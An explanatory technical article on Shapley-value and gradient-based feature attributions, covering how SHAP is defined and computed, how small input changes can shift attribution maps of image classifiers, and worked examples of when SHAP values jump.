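# Instability and unfaithfulness in Shapley-style explanations of machine learning models

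## How Shapley values are used to explain a prediction

Shapley-style methods explain individual predictions of a machine learning model by dividing the model's output among its input features, giving each feature a number for its share. The rule for the division comes from cooperative game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to split a group's earnings among its members. The best-known version in machine learning is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. People now use SHAP widely to justify high-stakes decisions, as Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. Critics say its scores can change sharply when the input barely changes, and can misstate which features decide the prediction or what would change it.

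A bank might use a model to decide on loans. Such a model is a classifier, which means it assigns each applicant to a class, here "lend" or "refuse". Many classifiers compute a numerical score and compare it with a cutoff. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) uses the simplest case, in which the class is the sign of the score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. If the bank looked only at income and debt, each possible applicant would be a point on a two-dimensional plot, and the boundary would be the line or curve between the refusals and the loans.

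A bank that scores applicants with a short formula can show them the formula, but hundreds of decision trees or a neural network would be much harder to read. The bank can instead give a post-hoc explanation of a prediction, which a separate procedure produces after training without changing the model. SHAP produces an attribution, a list of numbers, one per input feature, meant to show how much each feature contributed to one prediction. A refused applicant might see −0.20 for income, −0.15 for existing debt and +0.05 for years in the same job.

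### Shapley's rule

Lundberg and Lee asked people recruited online how three men should divide their winnings from a quiz. Together the men earn as many dollars as the best of them got answers right. The first man gets 5 right, the second 4 and the third none, so they have $5 to divide. Shapley's solution is to imagine the men joining one at a time in random order, and to pay each man the average amount his arrival adds to the total. The first man adds $5 if he arrives before the second and $1 if he arrives after, so he gets $3. The second adds $4 if he arrives before the first and nothing if he arrives after, so he gets $2. The third never adds anything, so he gets nothing. Lundberg and Lee report that the participants' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with two rival attribution methods.

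In general, a game has d players and a payoff v(S) for every coalition S, a coalition being any subset of the players. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The right-hand bracket is the marginal contribution of i, the amount that i adds by joining S. The left-hand bracket is a weight. It equals the probability that, in a random order of arrival, exactly the members of S come before i.

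Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four axioms. The payments must add up to what the whole group earns (efficiency). Two players who add the same amount to every coalition must get the same payment (symmetry), and a player who never adds anything must get nothing (dummy). When two games are combined, each player's payment must be the sum of their payments in the two games (additivity). Sarpong and Commey (2026) sketch the proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They start with a game in which a coalition earns 1 if it includes every member of a particular group, and nothing otherwise. Players outside the group get nothing by the dummy axiom, and the members split the 1 equally by symmetry and efficiency. Every other game is a weighted sum of games like this one, so additivity determines its payments too.

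Lundberg and Lee restated the conditions for machine learning and wrongly claimed that symmetry was redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) give a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Their model multiplies three features, all equal to 1, and absent features are almost always 0. Adding the features in a fixed order and crediting each with the change it makes to the output meets all of Lundberg and Lee's remaining conditions. Yet this procedure gives the last feature all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each feature a third. Van Batenburg also finds that symmetry is needed and proves the theorem with it restored. The error does not affect the Shapley value itself, but it persists in Sarpong and Commey, who repeat the version without symmetry.

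### From a game to a model

Applied to a loan decision, the rule treats the features as the players and the model's output for this applicant as the payoff. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains that a machine learning model is not itself a game, because the formula needs a payoff for every coalition, including "income and nothing else", while a classifier with ten inputs needs all ten values to produce an output. Whoever computes the explanation must therefore first choose a value function, which defines what counts as the model's output when only some features are known.

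In practice, this means choosing a removal rule, which is a way to fill in the absent features. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) expresses the three common rules as a single operation that keeps the applicant's values for the known features and averages the model's output over a distribution of replacement values for the rest. The rules differ in which distribution they use.

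- The **baseline** rule takes every replacement value from one fixed reference input, such as an applicant who is average in all respects.
- The **marginal** rule takes them from background data, a sample of real applicants, regardless of the known features. To get the payoff for income alone, one pastes this applicant's income into each background applicant's file, runs the model on all the files and averages.
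- The **conditional** rule takes them from the data given the known features. The payoff for income alone is then the average output among people who have this applicant's income.

A case with two features shows how much depends on the choice. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies its two inputs. It can be read as a crude lending rule in which the first feature is 1 for a low income, the second is 1 for an earlier default, and the model outputs 1 (refuse) only if both are 1. The applicant has both problems, so the output is 1.

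If the baseline applicant has neither a low income nor a default, the output is 0 when no features are known. It is still 0 when only one is known, because the other stays at its baseline value of 0, and it is 1 when both are known. The feature filled in second therefore adds 1 and the first adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2. If the baseline applicant instead has a low income but no default, filling in the low income of the applicant being explained changes nothing, so the default gets all the credit.

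For the other two rules, suppose the background data contain four people: two with neither problem, one with only a low income and one with both. The average output is 1/4. Under the marginal rule, the payoff for low income alone is the share of the four who have defaulted, 1/4. The payoff for the default alone is the share with a low income, 1/2. Low income adds 0 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second, an average of 1/4. The default adds 1/4 if it comes first and 3/4 if it comes second, an average of 1/2.

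The conditional rule averages only over matching people. One of the two people with a low income is refused, so the payoff for low income is 1/2. The only person with a default also has a low income and is refused, so the payoff for the default is 1. Averaging over the two orders again gives 1/8 for low income and 5/8 for the default.

| Absent features come from | Low income | Earlier default | Sum |
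|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline applicant with neither problem | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Baseline applicant with low income only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Background data, marginal | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Background data, conditional | 1/8 | 5/8 | 3/4 |

Every row uses the same model and applicant, and none contains an arithmetic error. The conditional rule assigns more to the default because, in these data, learning of a default also reveals a low income. The marginal row is the average of four baseline attributions, one for each background person, and *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that this always holds. Shapley's uniqueness theorem cannot be used to choose among the rows, since it applies only once someone has fixed the payoffs. Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result meaningless for this reason. That seems too strong for any one value function, but it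 is a fair reply to the claim that the axioms identify one correct explanation of a model.

The name SHAP is used for both the conditional and marginal rules. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional rule, then assumed for convenience that features are independent, which makes the two rules equivalent. Real features are rarely independent. Popular programs such as Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP usually compute the marginal version, according to *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025).

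The marginal rule can create applicants unlike any real person, and the model's output on them then counts toward the explanation. The conditional rule needs a distribution that is usually unknown, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out, so it has to be modeled. Looking for matching people in the data quickly fails. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which perhaps nobody else in the data shares. Sundararajan and Najmi work out the extreme case, in which all of an applicant's values are unique in the data. Any single known feature then identifies the applicant, and every feature gets the same attribution whatever the model does.

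### What the numbers add up to

Under the marginal and conditional rules, the payoff with nothing known is the model's average prediction. By the efficiency axiom, SHAP values therefore sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. If the average applicant scores 0.60 and this one scores 0.25, the attributions add up to −0.35, whatever the bank's cutoff is. With a single baseline, the baseline's score replaces the average.

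Linear models make the meaning of a single SHAP value easy to see. Suppose the score is a constant plus a weight wᵢ times each feature xᵢ. Replacing a background applicant's value zᵢ with this applicant's xᵢ changes the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − zᵢ), no matter which other features are present. Every order of arrival gives the same contribution, so the only averaging left is over the background data:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − mean of feature i)

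A feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the mean. If each extra $1,000 of income adds 0.01 to the score, and the applicant earns $30,000 where the mean is $45,000, income gets −0.15. The formula holds for the marginal rule and for a baseline at the mean. (Lundberg and Lee's version gives the model's constant term as the starting point of the sum. It should be the average prediction, or the total comes out wrong.)

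A baseline of all zeros is riskier because zero often has no particular meaning. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model that includes gender. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 in the equivalent model for data that code men as 1.

### Computing the values

With d features there are 2^d coalitions, each with its own payoff to compute. That is about a million coalitions for twenty features and a billion for thirty. For some models, there is probably no efficient way to compute exact values. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that exact computation can be intractable even for a classifier as simple as logistic regression with independent features. Marzouk and colleagues found that the difficulty also depends on how features are removed. For decision trees and linear regression, baseline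 and marginal values can be computed in polynomial time, but conditional values are NP-hard to compute under the data's observed distribution. For neural networks, even baseline values are intractable.

Kernel SHAP, from the original 2017 paper, works for any model. It draws a sample of coalitions, computes the payoff of each, and fits a linear regression that predicts the payoff from which features are present. Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make the regression coefficients equal the Shapley values when the sample includes every coalition:

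weight of S = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

Here C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. With ten features, a coalition of one feature gets a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five about 0.0014, so the fit depends most on coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces the regression to match both exactly and so guarantees efficiency.

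Permutation SHAP samples random orders in which the features arrive. It adds the features one by one in each order, then averages each feature's contributions over the orders. Each order gives a contribution for every feature, and these sum to the total that efficiency requires, so the averages do too, however few orders are sampled. Like Kernel SHAP, it produces estimates with sampling noise.

Both methods take a lot of computation. Hwang and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP on a credit dataset with ten features, using 1,024 coalitions and 100 background applicants. Each explained applicant required about 100,000 model evaluations, and explaining 9,000 applicants took roughly 24 hours on one graphics processor.

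TreeSHAP avoids the sampling by using the structure of decision trees. A tree sends each applicant through a series of splits to a leaf that holds the output. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether an applicant reaches it, so the algorithm can track what proportion of all coalitions end up at each leaf without listing every coalition. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) used this to cut the computation time for trees from exponential to low-order polynomial. Shapley values are additive, so one can explain each tree in an ensemble separately and add the results.

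The interventional version of TreeSHAP computes marginal values exactly, while the path-dependent version approximates conditional values. When the path-dependent version reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that went that way. Its output is the same on every run, but Chen and colleagues classify it as a biased estimate because those weights only roughly match the true conditional distribution.

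### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Two other attribution methods, both common for neural networks, are close relatives of SHAP. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The gradient of a model is its rate of change with respect to each feature, and it makes a poor attribution by itself. In their example, a function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is plainly the reason why the output is 1. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from a baseline b to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance:

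IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

For the flat function this gives 1, as it should. As with baseline Shapley values, the attributions sum to f(x) − f(b).

Integrated gradients is related to Shapley's rule through the Aumann–Shapley value from economics, which extends the rule from players who are either in or out to continuous quantities. Sundararajan and Najmi explain it by dividing each feature's change into many tiny steps and treating every step as a player. If these players arrive in random order, the features rise almost in proportion to one another, and as the steps shrink, their path approaches the straight line used by integrated gradients. Ordinary Shapley values change each feature from its baseline to its input value in a single step, so the two methods can disagree. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero,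 integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which also starts from a reference input. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on the reference, then works backward from the output, dividing each neuron's difference among the neurons that feed it. One backward pass gives scores for all the inputs. Deep SHAP, another method in Lundberg and Lee's paper, also works backward layer by layer, but divides the differences using the SHAP values of each small component of the network.

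Deep SHAP is fast, but its result depends on how the network arranges its calculation. Sundararajan and Najmi show this by returning to the product of three features, each equal to 1, with a baseline of zero. If the network multiplies the first two features and then the third, Deep SHAP gives scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies the last two first, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both networks compute the same function, and its actual Shapley values are 1/3 each.

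### Accuracy, stability and faithfulness

A SHAP explanation can be faulty in several ways, and the remedies differ. One fault is estimation error, which means that the reported numbers may differ from the exact Shapley values of the chosen game. More samples reduce this error in Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP, and interventional TreeSHAP does not have it.

Stability is a separate matter and comes in two forms. Input stability means that similar inputs receive similar attributions. Lin and colleagues study it assuming that every payoff is exact, so any jump they find comes from the attribution itself, and no amount of sampling would remove it. Run-to-run variation is the difference between attributions when the same method is run repeatedly on the same model and input. Reducing this variation does not guarantee accuracy. Hwang and colleagues found that replacing the background sample with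 a few cluster centers made repeated runs agree better, but the values could end up far from those for the full training data.

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model computes. The term means little unless we specify which aspect of the model the explanation should match, such as the features its formula uses, its response to small changes in the input, or the change that would reverse its decision. For example, if a linear model refuses an applicant whose income is exactly average, the SHAP value of income is zero. That value is exact, changes smoothly with income, and correctly reflects that income does not move this applicant's score away from the average. Yet raising the applicant's income might still be the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

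## How small image changes alter gradient-based attributions

The worry that attributions lack input stability comes largely from research on image classifiers. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered images too slightly for people to notice. The network's predicted labels stayed the same, but the attributions changed greatly.

An attribution for an image gives each pixel a score, and people usually view it as a heat map in which the highest-scoring pixels are brightest. A doctor might use such a map to decide where to take a biopsy. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that it would be disconcerting if two scans looked identical and got the same correct diagnosis, but their maps highlighted different tissue.

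### Changing the map but not the label

Ghorbani and colleagues treated the search for such images as an optimization problem. Given an image x with attribution I(x), they looked for the perturbation δ that solves

maximize D( I(x), I(x + δ) )
subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, and the same predicted label for x and x + δ

Here D measures how much the two attributions differ, and ε limits how much any pixel value can change. Many of their results use an ε of 8, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 255.

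They compared four kinds of perturbation. The simplest randomly adds or subtracts ε at each pixel. The top-k perturbation lowers the scores of the k pixels that ranked highest in the original map. The mass-center perturbation moves the map's center of mass as far as possible, and the targeted perturbation raises the scores in a region that the attacker picks in advance. For the last three, an algorithm took 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increased D, while limiting each pixel's total change to ε. Among the images that still had the original label, it then kept the one whose map had changed most.

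The main test used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, had labeled correctly. A second test used CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller pictures. The researchers compared attribution maps by the rank correlation of all the pixel scores and by how many of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

Even random changes of size 8 reduced the average overlap between the top 1,000 pixels before and after the change to less than 30%. The top-k and mass-center perturbations altered the attributions far more, without changing any label or significantly changing the network's confidence. In one targeted example, the network correctly recognized a trailer truck before and after the perturbation, but the highlighted area moved from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was harder to disturb on every measure than simple gradients and DeepLIFT, the other two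 methods in the main test. Ghorbani and colleagues did not test SHAP.

The 30% figure compares with an expected overlap of about 2% for two unrelated sets of 1,000 pixels, since a typical ImageNet input has about 50,000. Ghorbani and colleagues also note that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and mostly rearranged scores locally.

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that the overlap measure makes attributions look more fragile than they are, because it counts a highlight that shifts by one pixel as a complete miss. They repeated the perturbations with a looser measure that accepts a match anywhere in a small window around a top pixel. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a 3×3-pixel window raised the overlap for integrated gradients from about 40% to over 90%.

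Some of that increase would occur by chance, though. An MNIST image has only 784 pixels and the comparison used the top 100, so even randomly scattered pixels would match about two-thirds of the time. The criticism is strongest against the random-noise result. It does not explain a highlight that moves from a truck to a cloud, because that shift is much larger than a pixel or two.

### Why a small change can turn the gradient

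Let S(x) be the network's score for the predicted class. The simple gradient method uses the gradient ∇S(x) itself as the attribution. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, so its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient for pixel i changes as pixel j changes. For a small perturbation δ,

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

A linear model S = w·x has gradient w at every input and a Hessian of zero, so no perturbation can change the attribution. A gradient can therefore be unstable only if the model has some curvature.

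The simplest curved model passes the weighted sum through a nonlinear function g, so that S = g(w·x). Its gradient is g′(w·x)w and its Hessian is g″(w·x)wwᵀ. Multiplying the Hessian by δ and dividing by the original gradient gives the relative change in each pixel's score:

relative change = (w·δ) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most ε maximizes w·δ by changing every value by exactly ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Then w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weight vector has length 1 and its d weights are equal in size, each has size 1/√d, so their absolute values sum to √d and the relative change is proportional to ε√d. With enough pixel values, this change can be large even when the change to each one is imperceptible.

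A color ImageNet input has about 150,000 values and a CIFAR-10 input about 3,000, so the same ε would have about seven times as much effect on the ImageNet input. Ghorbani and colleagues found the CIFAR-10 maps harder to disturb, although the two tests also used different networks. In this model, the effect of random noise does not grow with the number of pixels, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel and w·δ stays around ε.

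This one-unit model accounts for the size of the effect, but it cannot produce a different map. The relative change is the same for every pixel, so all the scores grow or shrink together and their ranking stays put. To change the ranking, the network needs at least two hidden units. Ghorbani and colleagues analyze a two-layer network with the score S = Σ vⱼ g(wⱼ·x), whose gradient is

∇S(x) = Σ vⱼ g′(wⱼ·x) wⱼ

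The gradient is a mixture of the units' weight patterns wⱼ in proportions that depend on the image. A perturbation that activates one unit and deactivates another replaces the second unit's pattern in the map with the first's.

The two-layer case also shows how an attacker can change the map without changing the label. In the one-unit model, the same perturbation changes both the gradient and the score the most, so an attack on the map could also change the label. With several units, the two directions can differ. The score changes fastest along the gradient, which mixes all the patterns wⱼ. If the patterns are orthogonal, the gradient changes fastest along the single pattern with the largest |vⱼ g″(wⱼ·x)| × ‖wⱼ‖². That pattern's unit is near a sharp bend in g but may contribute little to the gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10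 images and concluded that they can be orthogonal.

### Why the result does not transfer directly to SHAP

The function f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) is a small example of the same effect. A neural network can compute it exactly with a ReLU, an activation function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, because max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose a model outputs the larger of its two inputs, and the input moves from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00). The output is 1.00 at both points, but the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) because only x₁ affects the output at the first point and only x₂ at the second. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) flips as well. It gives all the credit to whichever input is larger along the straight line from the baseline, which is x₁ for the first point and x₂ for the second.

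Baseline Shapley values barely change between the two points. At the first point, the payoff is 0 with neither feature known, 1.00 with x₁ alone, 0.99 with x₂ alone and 1.00 with both. So x₁ adds 1.00 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes second, an average of 0.505. x₂ adds 0.99 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, an average of 0.495. At the second point, these averages swap, giving x₁ 0.495 and x₂ 0.505.

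| Method | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Baseline Shapley values | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

The difference arises because Shapley values depend on the model's outputs, while the other two methods depend on its slopes. When each input moves by 0.01, no payoff in this game can change by more than 0.01, but a slope can jump from 0 to 1. Lin and colleagues prove general stability bounds for SHAP that depend on how fast the model's output can change, not on its curvature. The experiment by Ghorbani and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about SHAP, though people often cite it against attribution methods in general.

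Integrated gradients is also unusually unstable in this example. The function bends along the line x₁ = x₂, which runs through the baseline, so the whole path switches sides at once. With a baseline of (0.5, 0), the same input change moves the attributions only from (0.50, 0) to about (0.48, 0.02), because just the last 2% of the path crosses the bend. Averaging along a path often reduces the effect of such a bend, which may be why integrated gradients was the most robust method in the experiment.

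The gradients in the table are all correct. At (1.00, 0.99), a tiny change in x₂ does not affect the output. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about their own results. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each of the two images, and the maps differ because the network itself is fragile. This is a good defense of the gradient as a measurement, but it is less help to the doctor with the biopsy needle, who wants to know which tissue matters and has little use for a fact that can stop being true after a change to the scan too small to see.

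### Curvature and smoothing

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made the attack more precise by altering an image until its map matched one they chose, for example giving a picture of a dog the map of a cat. They also required the network's whole output to stay nearly constant, which is stricter than keeping the label. The attack worked on six attribution methods, including integrated gradients, in tests on 100 randomly selected images per method. The typical change in the output was around 0.001.

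They explain this by the shape of the surface formed by all inputs that give the same output. The gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface, so if the surface curves, moving along it changes the gradient's direction but not the output. In the example above, the inputs with an output of 1.00 form a right-angled corner at (1, 1), and the move from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) goes around it. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (Chang and Lipson, 2019) similarly describes an ordinary adversarial attack as moving an image across the decision boundary, and an attack on the attribution as moving it along the boundary's contour.

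ReLU networks are full of such corners. Dombrowski and colleagues round them off by replacing each ReLU with the softplus function, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz)), which has a gentler bend when β is smaller. They prove that, for a softplus network,

change in the gradient's direction ≤ β × C × distance moved along the surface

where C depends on the network's weights. The bound holds in a neighborhood where the gradient does not get too close to zero. Halving β therefore halves the most that the direction can change, if C stays the same.

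Dombrowski and colleagues suggest replacing ReLU with softplus only when computing the explanation, usually with β near 1, and using the original network for predictions. This smoothing restored the original maps after an attack. Attackers who knew about the smoothing could still target it, but with much less success. An older method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. For a one-layer network, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to using softplus if the noise has the right distribution. SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 noisy copies, while the softplus method needs only one forward and one backward pass.

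With softplus smoothing (β = 1), the maximum function's gradient at (1.00, 0.99) is about (0.5025, 0.4975) and hardly changes when the inputs swap. But smoothing also raises the function's output at that point from 1.00 to about 1.69, so the stable gradient is that of a different function from the one that makes the prediction.

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a follow-up by Dombrowski and three colleagues, avoids this problem by changing the network. The researchers tried softplus activations, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a direct penalty on the size of the Hessian. Each made the maps harder to manipulate, and combining all three worked best.

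### Stability tests and guarantees in 2025

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual stability tests confuse instability caused by the attribution method with instability caused by the network. Their own test compares maps only for images that are close to the original and get a similar score from the network. When they trained good and bad networks on the same data, an existing stability measure ranked the attribution methods differently depending on the network, while theirs gave the same ranking for both. However, their definition of a similar score is loose, since the examples they show allow the predicted class's raw score to differ by up to 5, which can change the odds of that class by a factor of almost 150. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the network's output much closer to the original and still replaced the maps.

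Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity. Their fidelity test sets random groups of pixels to baseline values and checks whether the drop in the score correlates with the sum of those pixels' attributions. SmoothGrad's low fidelity is a reason not to judge a method by its stability alone, but the test favors some methods. Integrated gradients multiplies each slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline, which roughly matches what the test measures, whereas SmoothGrad only averages the slopes.

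In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) mark each pixel as important if it ranks in the top K% of the map, and repeat this for 100 noisy copies of the image. If a pixel gets the same mark often enough, they can guarantee with 99.9% confidence that no sufficiently small perturbation will change its mark in the smoothed map. They tested 12 attribution methods on ImageNet classifiers and found that simple gradients and integrated gradients had almost no pixels that qualified when maps were computed at the level of input pixels. The best results came from RISE, which hides random parts of the image and averages the resulting outputs, and from layer-wise relevance propagation, a relative of DeepLIFT.

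These numbers do not show that an invisible change can alter every pixel's mark in a gradient map, because the noise in the test was heavy. Its standard deviation was equivalent to about 38 on the 0-to-255 scale, if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The guarantee covers only perturbations with a total length of 0.10, while random changes of size 8 on the 0-to-255 scale to every value of an ImageNet image have a length of about 12.

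### Training flatter networks

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) tested adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it. This made gradient maps steadier when noise was added to the image, but the maps changed more relative to the change in the network's output. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training partly reversed that increase. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the instability score for simple gradients rose from 11.0 with ordinary training to 13.1 with adversarial training, then fell to 11.8 when the blur was added. On CIFAR-10, the blur made almost no difference.

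Accuracy on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, also fell, from 96% with ordinary training to 71% with adversarial training and 67% with the blur added. Kamath and colleagues had already found that the stability advantage of adversarial training disappeared on larger datasets.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, propose training with a larger learning rate, which requires less computation. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the network's weights. Large adjustments tend to move the network out of sharp valleys in the training loss and into flatter ones. Under idealized assumptions, the researchers prove that this also reduces curvature with respect to the input, the curvature that matters for gradient maps.

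They compared the main options on ImageNette with ResNet50 (a convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer). Their sensitivity score is the largest change they could find in the attribution map's direction under a small image perturbation, minus a penalty for changing the model's output. A score of 0 means no change.

| Method | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity |
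|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Softplus during training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Penalty on large input gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

Swapping softplus into ResNet50 after training made the maps perfectly steady but of no value, because accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Someone could use the smoothed network only for explanations and keep the original's accurate predictions, but the maps would then describe a network that classifies no better than chance. The larger learning rate made the maps about as steady as training with softplus did, improved accuracy, and took about a quarter of the computation that the gradient penalty required.

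Mehrpanah and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on small datasets, and have yet to test the method on full ImageNet or on pretrained transformers. The method also often fails for maps based on a transformer's attention weights, which show how strongly the network links different parts of the image. In standard attention these weights must sum to 1, and larger learning rates can then make the maps less stable. Switching to an unnormalized form of attention restored the benefit, but a network changed in this way cannot reuse a pretrained model's parameters.

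## When SHAP values jump and when they cannot

SHAP values depend on a model's outputs, not its curvature, so their stability depends on how quickly those outputs change. Even exact SHAP values can jump when the outputs change abruptly.

### Jumps that follow the prediction

The efficiency axiom requires an applicant's SHAP values to sum to the prediction minus a constant shared by all applicants. If two applicants' predictions differ by 0.40, the sums of their SHAP values must also differ by 0.40, however similar the applicants are.

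Suppose a bank's model uses ten features, and its score rises from 0.30 to 0.70 when income passes $40,000. If two applicants earn $39,900 and $40,100 and are otherwise identical, at least one of the ten SHAP values must differ between them by 0.04 or more. Income would probably account for most of the difference in score, but any method of dividing the credit that satisfies efficiency must produce a jump at least this large in some feature's value.

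In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) use the same fact in the other direction. They call SHAP values locally stable if, throughout some region around an input, each feature j's value stays within εⱼ of its value at that input. The prediction then stays within ε₁ + … + ε_d of its value at that input. SHAP values can therefore be stable only where the prediction is stable, and a user who gets a single explanation usually has no guarantee that it is.

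Their example is a random forest of 100 trees, with no depth limit, that predicts heart disease. They plotted the SHAP value of age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. Some values were positive and some negative, even among patients of almost the same age. The neighbors in such a plot may not be very similar, though. They built another plot the same way, and its 50 neighbors ranged in age from 29 to 62 and in cholesterol from 157 to 325 mg/dl. The forest's plot is a good reason not to generalize from one patient's SHAP values to similar patients, but it is weaker evidence about how SHAP values respond to tiny changes in a patient's data.

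### Jumps while the prediction stays the same

SHAP values can be unstable even when the prediction is stable. For example, suppose a small decision tree for loans has three features, each scaled from 0 to 1: length of credit history (x₁), repayment record (x₂) and savings (x₃). If x₁ is at most 0.5, the tree checks x₃; otherwise it checks x₂. It outputs 1 (lend) if that feature is above 0.5, and 0 (refuse) if not.

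An applicant with a perfect repayment record and full savings gets the loan regardless of how long their credit history is. If the history grows slightly, the input moves from (0.49, 1, 1) to (0.51, 1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0, 0), the payoffs are as follows.

| Known features | Payoff at (0.49, 1, 1) | Payoff at (0.51, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 |
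| x₁, x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₁, x₃ | 1 | 0 |
| x₂, x₃ | 1 | 1 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 1 |

At the first input, x₁ is below 0.5 whether it takes the applicant's value or the baseline's, so the tree always checks x₃. The payoff is 1 exactly when x₃ is known, so the SHAP values are (0, 0, 1).

At the second input, the tree checks x₂ if x₁ is known and x₃ if it is not. So x₂ adds 1 if it comes after x₁ and nothing if it comes before, which averages to 1/2. x₃ adds 1 only if it comes before x₁, so it also averages 1/2. Adding x₁ raises the payoff by 1 if only x₂ is already present, lowers it by 1 if only x₃ is, and otherwise changes nothing. These two effects cancel, so the SHAP values are (0, 1/2, 1/2).

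Half of the credit has moved from savings to the repayment record, although the prediction is 1 at both inputs and at every input in between. The only payoffs that changed are the tree's outputs for (0.51, 1, 0) and (0.51, 0, 1), which mix the applicant's values with the baseline's. The prediction is one of the eight payoffs that determine the SHAP values. Another, the payoff with nothing known, depends only on the baseline, but the other six can change while the prediction stays the same.

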